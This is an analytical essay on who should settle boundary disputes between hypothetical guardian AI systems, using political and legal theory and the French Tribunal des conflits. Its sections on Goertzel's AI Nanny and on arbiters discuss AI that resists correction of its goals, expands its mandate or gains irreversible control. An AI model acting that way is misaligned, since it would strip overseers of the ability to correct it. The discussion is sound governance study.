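# Who settles boundary disputes between separate AI systems that guard against catastrophe

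## Guardian AIs with divided duties and how their boundaries come into dispute

A guardian AI, or guardian, is an AI system with authority to prevent one kind of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. A written mandate limits what each guardian may watch, forbid or do. Nobody has built such a system. The idea comes from a small literature on using AI to protect people from dangerous technology. Most of this work describes either one system that does the whole job or a loose network of many. If guardians divide the job by kind of danger, they will sometimes disagree about whose mandate covers a case. This is a boundary dispute, and the arbiter is whoever or whatever settles it, whether a person, an institution, another AI system or a simple device.

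Very few people have written about who should settle boundary disputes between guardian AIs. The closest arguments are about states, courts and ordinary machines.

### The AI Nanny

The best-known precursor to guardian AIs is a single system with a much wider job. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody can practicably halt technology, that it lets people do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it. Goertzel wanted a good "Singularity", the hypothesised point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, but nobody knew how to build a machine that would reliably bring one about. A weaker AI that kept things under control in the meantime seemed easier to engineer. Like a human nanny, it would watch over people while they grew up and then leave.

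"Weaker" is relative here, since Goertzel wanted the Nanny's intelligence to be "somewhat above the human level", by which he meant perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. The Nanny would be connected to online and physical surveillance systems all over the world. It would also control a huge number of robots and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation.

Goertzel balanced these powers with a list of built-in goals and inhibitions. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its goals. It would also have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel called "somewhat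 arbitrary". A later academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), did not insist on an end date and allowed for a Nanny that would forestall the Singularity for good.

Other items on the 2011 list go well beyond guarding. The Nanny would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing. It would also prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. This last duty has no obvious limit, since a system charged with ending disease could find grounds to block many technologies that might interfere with that work.

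Goertzel answered a long list of objections, some more fully than others. One was that nobody can specify the goals precisely, and that a Nanny built to resist changes to its goals would also resist having a mistake corrected. Goertzel conceded that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. To the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, too late to undo it, Goertzel replied only "Oops." Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a different objection, reported by Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of the self-improving AI it was supposed to hold off.

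### Why divide the job

Turchin and colleagues see a trade-off in which a more capable Nanny can better control dangerous research but is harder for people to control. One of their weaker alternatives is "AI police", a net of narrow AI systems (systems built for a limited class of tasks) that would watch for self-improving AI and other dangers. They do not assign each system its own kind of danger, which would go a step further for much the same reasons.

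The plainest reason to divide guardian duties among several AIs is that each one then holds less power. A pathogen guardian needs access to laboratories and disease reports but not to the electricity grid, and if it goes wrong, the grid still has a working guardian. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, make a related case for many restricted AIs over one AI in charge. They argue that if people can constrain a single dominant AI by giving it the right goal, people should use that ability to set up many AIs with checks and balances instead. Their model is the US Constitution, whose drafters, on their reading, cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing an ideal government. They consider the loss of speed and efficiency acceptable. Delay could do much more harm among guardians than in a legislature, because a deadlocked parliament can usually wait a month,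 while an outbreak may require a response in less than a day.

A guardian with a narrow job is also easier to check. Virologists can test a pathogen guardian against cases from their own field, but no panel of experts could review everything that Goertzel's Nanny might do. And guardians could watch one another. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion (2026)* predicts that governments will need AI systems with distinct values, such as transparency or due process, to check other AI systems.

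Dividing duties does not automatically create such a check, though. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents share authority in software, distinguishes adding agents that can each bring about the same outcome from raising the number of participants who must act together to do so. Only the latter separates authority. By the same reasoning, adding more guardians does not check a pathogen guardian that can close a laboratory without their agreement.

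Finally, a narrow mandate has less room to grow. Human bodies with delegated powers, such as central banks and regulatory agencies, tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended, and Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, expects the pressure to be stronger in an authority far more capable than its overseers. A lone Nanny could expand with no other guardian to object. When duties are divided, a guardian that expands will sooner or later enter another's field, and the other may object. Some boundary disputes are therefore a sign that the division is working, and suppressing all of them would defeat part of its purpose.

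Somebody still has to settle boundary disputes between guardian AIs. Turchin and colleagues say that a world of many superhuman AIs would need "some mechanism for peaceful conflict resolution", but they do not specify one. Rost assumes a single superintelligent authority and leaves the case of several such authorities for separate treatment.

### Three kinds of dispute, and two kinds of answer

In an overlap, two or more guardians each claim the same case. Lawyers call this a positive conflict when it happens between courts. In a gap, which lawyers call a negative conflict, every guardian says the case belongs to another, so none acts. Clashing commands are orders that nobody can obey all at once. Two guardians can issue such orders even when they agree on their mandates and stay within them, as already happens with some automatic safety devices.

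An arbiter can issue a competence ruling, which decides only who may act, or a decision on the merits, which decides what should be done. If a court rules that a tax case belongs before a different court, it has made a competence ruling, and the taxpayer still does not know how much tax they owe.

The distinction matters for guardians because an arbiter that can only make competence rulings needs less knowledge and holds less power. It has to understand the mandates, but it doesn't have to know whether a virus is dangerous and can't give orders about it. If the distinction holds up, people could have an arbiter without putting another powerful AI or committee above the guardians.

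A division of duties does not always hold up. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a draft EU regulation on the right to collective action. Under the procedure they used, they were supposed to consider only whether the EU was the right level of government for the regulation. Rost cites an analysis by Fabbrini and Granat which found that the parliaments' opinions largely addressed whether the proposal was a good one. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the governments did not support it, and did not accept the objection about levels.

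An arbiter built for the purpose might be more disciplined than a parliament, which is a political body. But discipline alone will not remove the pull toward judging the merits, because if everyone knows what each guardian will order, choosing the guardian is very close to choosing the order. And when two guardians issue conflicting orders within their proper mandates, a ruling on which one has authority to act cannot settle the conflict, because both do. Something else, whether a ranking or a judgement on the merits, has to decide which order gives way.

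### Why better drafting does not remove the disputes

More careful drafting of the mandates is unlikely to prevent every dispute, for reasons Madison gave in *Federalist 37* in 1788, when he defended the proposed US Constitution against the charge that its wording was vague. The Constitution had to draw a line between federal and state authority, and Madison gave three reasons why no such line can be exact: the subject matter is complex, human faculties are imperfect, and words are too few and too ambiguous to fit every idea. He observed that Britain had worked harder than any other country to define the jurisdictions of its courts, yet British lawyers still argued about them constantly. New laws, he wrote, stay more or less obscure until "a series of particular discussions and adjudications" fixes their meaning.

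Madison was writing about governments. A very capable AI might draft mandates better than any convention of lawyers, which would help with the problem of imperfect faculties but do less about the imprecision of language. Madison argued that even God's meaning becomes dim when God addresses people in their own language. He also thought that words become less accurate as the things they describe become more complex and novel, and engineered viruses and advanced AI models are about as complex and novel as the subject of a mandate can be.

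Even perfectly worded mandates would overlap, because they name kinds of danger and a single event can combine several. Some kinds also include others. Peterson and colleagues treat biotechnology as a subset of nanotechnology, since both work with molecular machines, and today's cyberattacks as a small subset of what advanced AI will be able to do. On that classification, every pathogen case would fall to both a nanotechnology guardian and a pathogen guardian. They also describe the US electricity grid as open to cyberattack, with damage estimates of up to $1 trillion and repairs that would take months or longer. If an AI system attacked the grid, a cyber guardian, a grid guardian and an AI guardian would each have a good claim to the case.

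Assigning every event to exactly one guardian, say by its cause, would remove overlaps and gaps only on paper. Someone would have to classify each event early, when its cause may still be in doubt, and the guardians could disagree about the classification just as they disagreed about the mandate. Their commands could also still clash, because guardians dealing with separate events may need the same building or power line. Loosening the wording doesn't help much either, because broader mandates leave fewer gaps but produce more overlaps, and narrower ones do the reverse.

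Designers could also divide the work by stage instead of by danger. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) does this for ordinary information systems. AI agents propose actions, a rule-based engine decides whether signed policies allow them, and another layer issues the permit. This prevents a single faulty component from acting on its own error. The scheme still has an arbiter, because the layer that issues permits also arbitrates between competing proposals.

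### The data-centre case

The data-centre case is an invented example that combines all of this. A new virus is spreading. An unlicensed AI model in a data centre is designing treatments for it. The data centre shares a power line with a hospital district.

The AI-training guardian, whose mandate is to stop unlicensed models, orders the operators to shut down the run. The pathogen guardian has a mandate to contain outbreaks. It claims the run as outbreak response and orders the operators to continue. If they do, the training guardian can stop the run only by cutting the power, but the grid guardian, whose mandate is to keep electricity flowing to essential services, forbids anyone to cut the line.

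The training and pathogen guardians overlap because both claim the run, and their commands also clash. The grid guardian's mandate covers the line, not AI models or treatments, so it makes no claim on the run. Its commands still clash with the training guardian's, even though their claims don't overlap.

Suppose an arbiter rules on which guardian has competence over the run. If the ruling assigns it to the pathogen guardian, the model keeps working, the line stays up, and nothing further needs deciding. If the ruling assigns it to the training guardian, somebody must still decide on the merits whether stopping the model is worth the danger to hospital patients. An arbiter in a hurry would therefore have a reason to favour the pathogen guardian that has nothing to do with the wording of either mandate.

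A gap between the guardians' duties can arise at the same data centre. Suppose the model sends gene sequences to an automated laboratory that makes DNA to order. The sequences might be part of a vaccine or part of something much worse. The training guardian treats the laboratory's work as biology and leaves it to the pathogen guardian. The pathogen guardian treats the sequences as the output of an unlicensed model and leaves them to the training guardian. Both readings are defensible, and the laboratory makes the DNA. A gap like this is probably more dangerous than contrary orders, which at least alert people that something is wrong. When nobody has issued an order, an arbiter that waits for complaints may never hear of the case.

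There are five main answers to the question of who or what should settle such disputes. The bleakest is that whoever settles them is the real ruler, so dividing the guardians' duties only hides who holds power. A more hopeful answer is a court that rules on boundaries and leaves governing to others. A third is to send each dispute back to the people who delegated the powers. Some writers see no need for a final judge and would have the guardians settle disputes among themselves. The last answer, familiar from engineering, is to rank the commands before any dispute arises, so that the ranking can be applied without an arbiter.

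## The view that whoever settles the disputes is the real ruler

Thomas Hobbes argued against dividing authority in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War. He held that a state needs a sovereign, a single authority whose decisions are final and whose powers nobody else can limit. The sovereign could be a king or an assembly, but Hobbes ruled out sharing its powers among several independent holders, which is roughly what dividing duties among guardian AIs would do. Hobbes was writing about kings, parliaments and churches, and later writers on the same question had courts and presidents in mind, so applying their arguments to guardian AIs extends them to a case none of these writers discussed.

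### Hobbes on divided powers

Chapter 18 of *Leviathan* lists the powers that make a sovereign, including judging disputes, commanding the armed forces and raising money. Hobbes thought that each is useless without the others. A ruler who gives away the army "retains the judicature in vain", because nobody will carry out the judgments. Without a judge, people go back to protecting themselves by their own strength. Hobbes wrote that the English would never have split into armies and fought the Civil War if they had not believed that the King, the Lords and the Commons each held a share of these powers.

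Chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, describes a case closer to that of the AI guardians, because two authorities divide their work by subject. The church claims to rule on sin and the state on law. Hobbes held that sin is nothing other than breaking the law, so a church that declares what is sin also declares what is law. Everyone then has two masters who each expect obedience. Hobbes saw no solution except to put one under the other, which leaves a single sovereign.

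The operators in the data-centre case have two masters in this sense. The training and pathogen guardians give them opposite orders about the same run, and both describe the run correctly.

### The regress

Hobbes had an argument that also applies to the seemingly obvious remedy, an arbiter with strictly limited powers. He was attacking a slightly different idea, the opinion that a sovereign should be subject to the civil laws. He argued that laws above the sovereign require a judge above the sovereign, with power to punish. That judge is then the new sovereign, and by the same reasoning there must be a third to punish the second, "and so continually without end". Rewritten for guardians, the argument has six steps, each with its own premise.

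1. Guardians with separate mandates will sometimes disagree about who may act. (Premise: no drafting prevents every dispute, as Madison argued.)
2. They need an arbiter. Otherwise the stronger guardian gets its way, or each blocks the other. (Premise: guardians cannot reliably settle disputes by agreement, and no ranking fixed in advance can do it for them.)
3. If the arbiter's powers have limits, a guardian can object that a ruling goes beyond them. (Premise: the arbiter's mandate is no easier to read than the guardians' mandates.)
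4. Somebody above the arbiter must decide whether the objection is right. (Premise: a limit on power is real only if a superior enforces it.)
5. That second arbiter has limits too, and so needs a third, or has none. Since the chain must stop, the last arbiter has no limits. (Premise: the chain can end only in an arbiter, and it cannot loop back so that two arbiters check each other.)
6. The last arbiter therefore holds all the power that the guardians appeared to share. (Premise: whoever decides who may act also decides what happens, and can make the decision stick.)

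Steps 1 and 3 are hard to deny. Anyone who thinks guardians could manage with negotiation or a fixed ranking can challenge step 2. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the last three steps.

### Choosing the outcome by choosing the guardian

The data-centre case makes step 6 look plausible. Suppose an arbiter can assign any part of the case to any guardian, and everybody knows what each guardian will order. If the arbiter wants the run to continue, it assigns the run to the pathogen guardian. If it wants the run to stop, it assigns the run to the training guardian and also gives that guardian authority over the power line, in case the operators refuse. It could also split the case, assigning the run to the training guardian and the line to the grid guardian. If the operators then refuse to stop, the model keeps running even though the training guardian won the dispute.

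The arbiter says nothing about viruses, AI models or hospitals in any of these rulings. It could cite the wording of a mandate for most of them, and no reader could tell whether it had chosen the guardian or the outcome first.

This problem gets worse as the guardians become more reliable, because the arbiter can more accurately predict what it will get by choosing each one. The arbiter's choices also add up. If two guardians claim each of ten cases, the arbiter can assign them in 1,024 different ways, so even an arbiter that only assigns cases could produce a policy that no guardian had chosen and no person had approved.

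### A court with nobody above it

In January 1788, Madison wrote that adjudication would gradually settle the meaning of vague laws. That same month, the prospect alarmed Brutus, a New York opponent of the proposed US Constitution who was most likely Robert Yates. *Brutus XI* warned that the power to interpret the Constitution without appeal would let judges "mould the government" into almost any shape they pleased. Even a court that only draws the boundary between federal and state power decides how much power each side has.

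Two months later, in *Brutus XV*, the writer compared the design with England's. English judges also held office during good behaviour, but the House of Lords could correct their errors, and Parliament could pass a new law to clarify one they had misread. The American design gave judges the same secure tenure without these corrections, and Brutus wrote that people in that position soon feel "independent of heaven itself". Congress could not override the court's reading of the Constitution, and it could remove judges only for crimes, not for incompetence.

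Brutus also expected the judges to favour federal power, because the Constitution granted its main powers in vague terms and office-holders like to enlarge their offices. More federal law would mean more business for the federal courts, more dignity for the judges and probably more pay. Each ruling would set a precedent for the next, and few people would notice federal power growing because most cases would concern private individuals.

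The worry about slow accumulation applies well to guardians, because a ruling on which of two AI systems may inspect an obscure laboratory would attract even less attention than a lawsuit. The argument about motive is weaker, since an AI arbiter draws no salary, and whether it would care about its own importance depends on how people trained it. Whether real courts have grown as Brutus predicted is a separate, historical question.

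Brutus did not share Hobbes's conclusion. He still wanted someone to have the last word on the Constitution, but he wanted it to be elected legislators, because they would interpret it "at their peril" and voters could remove them at the next election.

### Schmitt on emergencies

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, looked for the sovereign in emergencies rather than in ordinary disputes. *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He meant deciding both that a situation is too abnormal for the usual rules and what to do about it. No rule can describe every emergency beforehand, so a person eventually has to decide without one.

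This is troubling for anyone designing guardians, because guardians exist to handle emergencies. The pathogen guardian's claim to the data centre depends on the virus counting as an outbreak, so whoever can declare the outbreak over can end that claim without changing the mandate. A fast-moving case that no mandate covers would give even more power to whoever decides what counts as an emergency.

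Schmitt returned to the subject in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), where "guardian" means something like an arbiter. He argued that a court could not do this job, because when the meaning of a provision is truly in doubt, a court that settles it is deciding what the provision will be from now on, which is a political act in legal form. Schmitt gave the role to the elected president of the Weimar Republic, who already held emergency powers under Article 48 of its constitution. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen defended constitutional courts in a reply the same year.

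In February 1933 President Hindenburg, on the advice of Hitler's cabinet, used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties. Schmitt's account describes fairly well where power lay in Germany, but it proved disastrous as advice about where to put it.

### One open sovereign, or no guardians

If the regress is sound, designers' only honest options are to build one guardian with openly final authority, something like Goertzel's AI Nanny, or to build none. Putting several guardians under an arbiter would give the arbiter the same authority but hide it, which is dangerous in itself. People would know to test a system whose final authority was open. With an arbiter, engineers and governments would examine the guardians closely but might treat the arbiter as a clerk, even though anyone who gained control of it could steer all the guardians at once.

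In a milder version, the people remain sovereign and leave daily business to others. Field (2020), in *A Puzzle for Hobbes's Conception of Political Unity*, attributes a version of this view to the political theorist Richard Tuck and others who follow Hobbes. On this view, a democratic people is a "sleeping" sovereign that can wake and hold its government to account, typically by a mass vote. Field criticises the split between sovereign and government, both as a reading of Hobbes and as an idea. Speed would also be a problem with guardians, since an outbreak may be out of control before anyone can organise a vote.

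A reader who accepts every step of the regress still has less reason than Hobbes had to choose a single sovereign. Hobbes admitted that unlimited power can be abused, but thought the harm trivial compared with the miseries of civil war. One of his reasons was that a ruler gains nothing by weakening the subjects, because the ruler's strength depends on theirs. That is true of a king, who needs healthy soldiers and taxpayers, but an AI Nanny that controlled robots and the factories that make them might not need people at all.

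### Final is not the same as unlimited

The historian F. H. Hinsley, whom Morris quotes in *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, described the original idea of sovereignty as that of a "final and absolute" political authority. The best-known reply to the regress, made by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguishes final authority from absolute authority. Hart's main target was the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who held that every legal system has a sovereign with no legal limits, but the reply also works against Hobbes.

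Hart's fourth chapter, *Sovereign and Subject*, bears on step 4, the claim that a limit requires a superior to enforce it. Hart imagined a king, Rex, whose word makes law. Suppose everyone, including the courts, accepts a rule that no law of Rex's is valid if it allows imprisonment without trial. Rex takes orders from nobody, so he disobeys nobody if he issues such a law. He just fails to make a law, much as a person who signs a will without witnesses may fail to make a will. Hart calls this limit a disability rather than a duty. Rex is still the highest lawmaker, even though his power has a legal limit.

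An arbiter could have the same kind of disability. Its mandate might let it assign a case only to a guardian that has claimed it. If it then gave the run to the grid guardian, which never claimed it, the ruling would be void and the operators could ignore it. With software, designers could go further than Hart's courts and build an arbiter that can output only the name of one of the claimants.

A follower of Hobbes will ask who decides that a ruling is void, and will call that person the sovereign. Austin similarly argued that where a legislature's powers are limited, the electorate is sovereign. Hart replied that some constitutions set limits that no amending body can remove. Even the large majorities that can amend the US Constitution cannot take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, so it is hard to say who the unlimited sovereign would be on that point.

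Bishop Hoadly, an eighteenth-century English churchman, gave a famous version of step 6, the claim that the last arbiter holds all the power. He said that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote them. Hart's seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, answers Hoadly with the example of a game. Players who have been keeping score themselves appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. From then on, the score is whatever the scorer says it is, in the sense that nobody can challenge it. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If a cricket scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the ruling is wrong even though it counts.

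Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the scorer decides. In that game the scorer could not make a mistake, because there would be no other rule to misapply. An ordinary game such as cricket can survive a few bad rulings, but if they become common, the players either stop accepting them or are no longer playing that game.

The difference matters for guardians because people can act on mistakes they can recognise. If an arbiter assigned the automated laboratory's DNA order to the grid guardian, anyone could see that the ruling was wrong, even if it stood for that day, and people could replace the arbiter before the next dispute. But that mistake is easy to see because the mandates have a clear core, and DNA is clearly not part of the electricity grid. Both mandates cover the run, so there the arbiter really does choose. Hart accepted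 that judges make such choices where a rule is unclear. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he argued only that their discretion falls short of "scorer's discretion".

Hart also conceded that courts have much more power than scorers, because a court's ruling becomes a rule for later cases, which is what worried Brutus. Designers could keep an arbiter's rulings from setting precedent, but then the guardians would learn less from each ruling about where their boundaries lie.

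The other concerns the most basic constitutional questions, where courts sometimes take a power that nobody clearly gave them and gain the authority afterwards because people go along with it. Hart's example was the English Court of Criminal Appeal, which ruled that its own precedents did not bind it in matters of personal liberty. Before the ruling, it was unclear whether the court had the power to do this, but afterwards judges followed the ruling as law.

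So an arbiter's limits hold only while most of those involved treat them as limits. Hart thought this was true of every rule and was not an objection to any of them, since promises bind people today even though everybody could start breaking them tomorrow. That seems right as an account of what rules are. It is less reassuring to an engineer, who has to estimate how likely the arbiter is to exceed its limits and may get no chance to restore them if it does.

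### Where the chain ends

Step 5 assumes that the chain of arbiters can end only in another arbiter. The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), held that it ends in a convention, which people keep up because they expect one another to. Zenzinger's *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, explains the account of power behind this using two people who each want to rule. Each ranks ruling first, being ruled by the other second, and having two rival rulers, which amounts to having none, third. If both settle on the same ruler, neither can do better by switching alone, so there are two stable outcomes, one for each possible ruler. People might reach one by bargaining or repeated votes. Whoever rules does so because the others have settled on that person. Zenzinger adds that, in Hampton's view, the people Hobbes describes don't need an absolute sovereign.

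The same approach offers an answer to Hobbes's point that judging is useless without force. Hampton used David Hume's example of neighbours who would all benefit from draining a meadow. If two of three neighbours could do the job, each would most like the other two to do it, but would rather help one willing neighbour than leave the meadow wet. Guardians might enforce rulings the same way. If the arbiter ruled against the training guardian, and the other two guardians together could make it comply, they might have reason to do so, and the arbiter would need no force of its own. The arbiter would then be much weaker than Hobbes's sovereign, who commands the army as well as the courts.

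Hobbes thought a contract with the ruled could not bind a ruler, because there would be no judge to say who had broken it. *A Governing Convention?* (2013) replies that this is true only if a contract means promises that a third party can enforce. In a repeated game, the ruled can obey for as long as they get satisfactory benefits in return, which makes the arrangement self-enforcing. Guardians and people could keep an arbiter in check the same way, provided they can still stop obeying it. No such arrangement could restrain an arbiter with irreversible control over the guardians.

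Zenzinger doubts that Hampton's account works for short-sighted people. Some do not realise that they will meet again, so they hold out for their own way every time. Others care too little about the future to want what a negotiated outcome would bring them, and are likely to walk away. The objection is serious for guardians because their job comes close to requiring disregard for the future. A guardian built to prevent catastrophe may treat any case as the one that ends everything, and so see no value in future cooperation. Designers would have to train guardians to accept some rulings that they consider dangerous, even though their purpose is to prevent catastrophe.

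Legal philosophers still disagree about what a legal system ultimately rests on. *The Idea of a Constitution* summarises Hart's answer as a settled practice among officials and Kelsen's as a norm that lawyers have to presuppose. In 1982 Jules Coleman and Gerald Postema proposed that it was a convention for coordinating behaviour, though *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* reports that this view has since lost some support. None of these foundations is a ruler with unlimited powers. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that complex systems such as the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma if sufficiently definite rules govern them. It also notes, as Hobbes did, that the power to enforce has to follow the power to decide.

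A convention can explain why everybody obeys the arbiter, but it cannot decide a new case. Somebody still has to decide which guardian is responsible for the run. Hobbes is right that some disputes need a final decision, because without one the guardians may obstruct each other until the harm is done. It doesn't follow that whoever makes that decision holds every power, or that the same arbiter must settle every dispute.

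In the data-centre case, the final decision could rest with an arbiter that chooses between the two guardians that claimed the run, has no say over the power line, and loses its post if it rules badly. It would still have a lot of power over that run, because it would decide whether the model goes on designing treatments. But it could not order a compromise that neither guardian had proposed, such as pausing the model for an hour while virologists examine its work, and it would have no power over cases where the guardians agree.

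## The view that a court can settle boundaries without ruling

Since 1872 France has had a court that does little except decide which other court should hear a case. Its example suggests, contrary to Hobbes, that a body can make final decisions without becoming a ruler if it has few enough other powers.

### Judgment without force

In May 1788, two months after *Brutus XV*, Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 78* that judges would be the least dangerous part of the proposed American government. He reasoned that the executive would command the armed forces and the legislature would control public money, while the courts would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and would need the executive's help even to enforce their judgments.

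Hamilton also answered the charge that a court must be superior to any body whose acts it can declare void. Congress has only the powers that the people delegated to it, so any act outside those powers is void from the start. A judge who says so puts the people's decision above that of Congress, and the people rank above both Congress and the judge. By the same reasoning, an arbiter that finds that a power line falls outside the training guardian's mandate is applying a limit already set by the people who wrote the mandate, so it does not outrank the guardian.

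The argument is strongest where the limit is plain. Hamilton said courts must strike down acts contrary to the "manifest tenor" of the Constitution, but guardians will mostly dispute cases where their mandates are unclear. Some critics feared that judges would substitute their own wishes for the law. He replied that judges could do this in any lawsuit, so the objection would rule out having separate judges at all. That is a fair reply about judges in general, but it doesn't show how much damage a wilful judge could do.

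Hamilton's reassurance was also conditional. He wrote that liberty had nothing to fear from the courts alone but everything to fear from their union with another branch, which could exist even if the two were separate in name. An arbiter that runs on the training guardian's computers, or that the same company can retrain, would be separate only in name. Hamilton's remedy was to let judges keep their posts during good behaviour. For an AI arbiter, this would mean restricting who may alter it, which would also make its faults harder to correct.

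In *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* (1931), Hans Kelsen answered a harder objection from Schmitt, who claimed that a court makes a political decision whenever it settles a truly doubtful provision. Kelsen accepted much of this. He argued that every court makes some political choice when it applies an unclear rule, and that a legislature just makes more of them. If making such choices disqualified constitutional courts, it would disqualify all other courts too.

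His positive case rested on the old principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Constitutional limits exist to restrain the bodies most able to break them, and the president, whom Schmitt wanted as arbiter, was one of those bodies. In *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Vinx also rejects Schmitt's alternative, because it gives individuals and minorities too little protection. The principle rules out letting the most capable guardian decide all the boundaries, which would be the simplest arrangement.

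In a 1929 essay, Kelsen warned against constitutions that tell a court to enforce ideals such as justice or equality without defining them, because the court would gain power that nobody had meant to give it. A mandate covering training runs above a stated amount of computing power leaves an arbiter much less discretion than one covering "dangerous AI".

### The Tribunal des conflits

France has two separate court systems. The administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État, hear most disputes with public authorities. The ordinary courts, headed by the Cour de cassation, hear civil and criminal cases. The Tribunal des conflits decides which system a case belongs to. Each of the two highest courts elects four of its own judges to three-year terms on the Tribunal, and the presidency alternates between the two groups.

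Overlaps reach the Tribunal by a one-sided route. *Compétence de la juridiction administrative* (Revue générale du droit, 2021) traces it to a 1790 law meant to protect the administration from ordinary judges. If the prefect, the state's local representative, thinks an ordinary court lacks jurisdiction over a case, the prefect first asks the court to decline it. If the court refuses, the prefect has fifteen days to issue a reasoned order "raising the conflict", and the court must then stop until the Tribunal has ruled. Ministers once had a similar power to claim cases back from the Conseil d'État, but none ever used it, and the 2015 reform abolished it.

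The Tribunal also resolves cases that both court systems decline. In February 1934, on the day of a far-right riot in Paris, police attacked a couple named Cuvillier who were out walking. A statute sent claims for riot damage to the ordinary courts. The ordinary court held that the riot had not yet begun when the police attacked, so it declined the case. The administrative court held that the riot statute did apply, so it declined the case too. The Tribunal sent the couple back to the ordinary courts in June 1945, more than eleven years after the attack.

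Since 1960 a simple rule has prevented most gaps. If a court in one system has declined a case in a final judgment, a court in the other system that also wants to decline it must refer it to the Tribunal instead. The rule has sometimes failed, for example when the first judgment never became final because nobody had properly served it on the parties. Judges also overused the rule, referring easy cases and lengthening proceedings it was supposed to shorten.

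These referrals make up most of the Tribunal's work. Of the 57 cases it decided in 2012, lower courts had referred 33, most of them to prevent a gap, and prefects had raised only five as overlaps, according to figures attached to the report of the Groupe de travail sur la réforme du Tribunal des conflits (2013), a working group of judges, lawyers and professors. The Tribunal decided 57 cases again in 2015, 30 in 2019 and 25 in 2020. If guardians behaved at all like courts, an arbiter would spend more time assigning cases that no guardian wanted than deciding between guardians that claimed the same case. They may not, since judges with full dockets have a reason to decline work, which a guardian trained to prevent catastrophe may lack.

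The Tribunal des conflits is slow by the standards of an outbreak. It reported an average of 6.2 months per case for 2013, and the reform of 2015 set a limit of three months, which can be extended by two months in overlaps. But this limit does not prevent delays elsewhere in the process. In *Région Ile-de-France c/ M. N. et autres* (2015), the prefect objected in October 2014, the file reached the Tribunal the following July, and the ruling came in November.

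### Blanco and the minister's vote

The Tribunal's most famous ruling shows how much can depend on which court hears a case. In 1871 a wagon from a state tobacco factory in Bordeaux ran over a young girl, Agnès Blanco. Her father sued the state in an ordinary court, and the prefect objected. In 1873 the Tribunal sent the case to the administrative courts without deciding whether Agnès should receive anything. The Conseil d'État later awarded her a pension for life.

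But the Tribunal explained its choice by saying that the Civil Code's rules on liability between private people do not govern the state's liability, which has its own rules. Its choice of court also decided which kind of law would apply, and lawyers came to treat the ruling as a foundation of French administrative law.

The eight judges had split evenly in *Blanco*, and the justice minister, who then presided over the Tribunal, broke the tie. A member of the government therefore decided which court would hear a claim against the government. Ministers broke ties only eleven times in more than 3,000 decisions. The last time was in 1997, in a case about two stowaways whom the police were holding on a ship. Pierre Sargos, one of the judges, resigned over the minister's intervention.

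The best evidence for equal membership is that the judges rarely tied. If each group had always voted for its own court system, every contested case would have ended four to four. Many of the 3,000 cases were no doubt easy, so the rarity of ties does not prove that the judges were impartial in the hard ones. But it does show that an arbiter whose members come from rival institutions need not be constantly deadlocked.

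The working group wanted the minister to stop breaking ties, and it considered several alternatives. A ninth member from outside would in practice decide every tied case alone. A casting vote for the president would end the equality between the two groups. Drawing lots for an odd-numbered panel would look like leaving the decision to chance. Since 2015, the same eight judges deliberate a second time after a tie, and if they are still tied, four more join them, two from each group, as the Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire du 31 mars 2015 de présentation du décret n° 2015-233* (2015) explains.

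A panel of twelve judges can tie, just as a panel of eight can. The working group trusted that new arguments, and the judges' duty not to leave a case undecided, would produce a majority. That is reasonable for a court that has months to decide, but a panel ruling on a dispute between guardian systems might still be deadlocked when the harm occurs.

The Tribunal also has less influence over later cases than *Blanco* suggests. In 1955 it held that a holiday camp run by a ministry resembled a private one, so the ordinary courts should hear a claim over an injured child. The same reasoning should have covered day centres and nurseries. But the Conseil d'État kept finding some feature that made the next case different, the Cour de cassation took a similar line, and in 1983 the Tribunal gave up the doctrine. The Revue générale du droit concludes that the Tribunal is not a supreme court, because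 it cannot make either system adopt its case law. Brutus feared a court that would extend its power with every ruling, but other courts could decline to apply the Tribunal's reasoning to new cases.

### The exception of 1932

A ruling on which authority is competent doesn't help when both are competent but their decisions make no sense together. A man named Rosay was hurt when a private vehicle collided with a military one. He sued the private driver in the ordinary courts, which found the driver not responsible. He then sued the state in the administrative courts, where the Conseil d'État found the military driver not responsible either. Somebody plainly owed Rosay compensation, but each court had acted within its powers, so there was no boundary dispute for the Tribunal to settle.

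The case caused a scandal, and in April 1932 parliament gave the Tribunal power to decide the merits where final judgments from the two systems contradict each other and leave a person without justice. It made the law retroactive so that Rosay could benefit. The power has rarely been used. Nobody invoked it in 2011 or 2012, and there were two applications in 2013.

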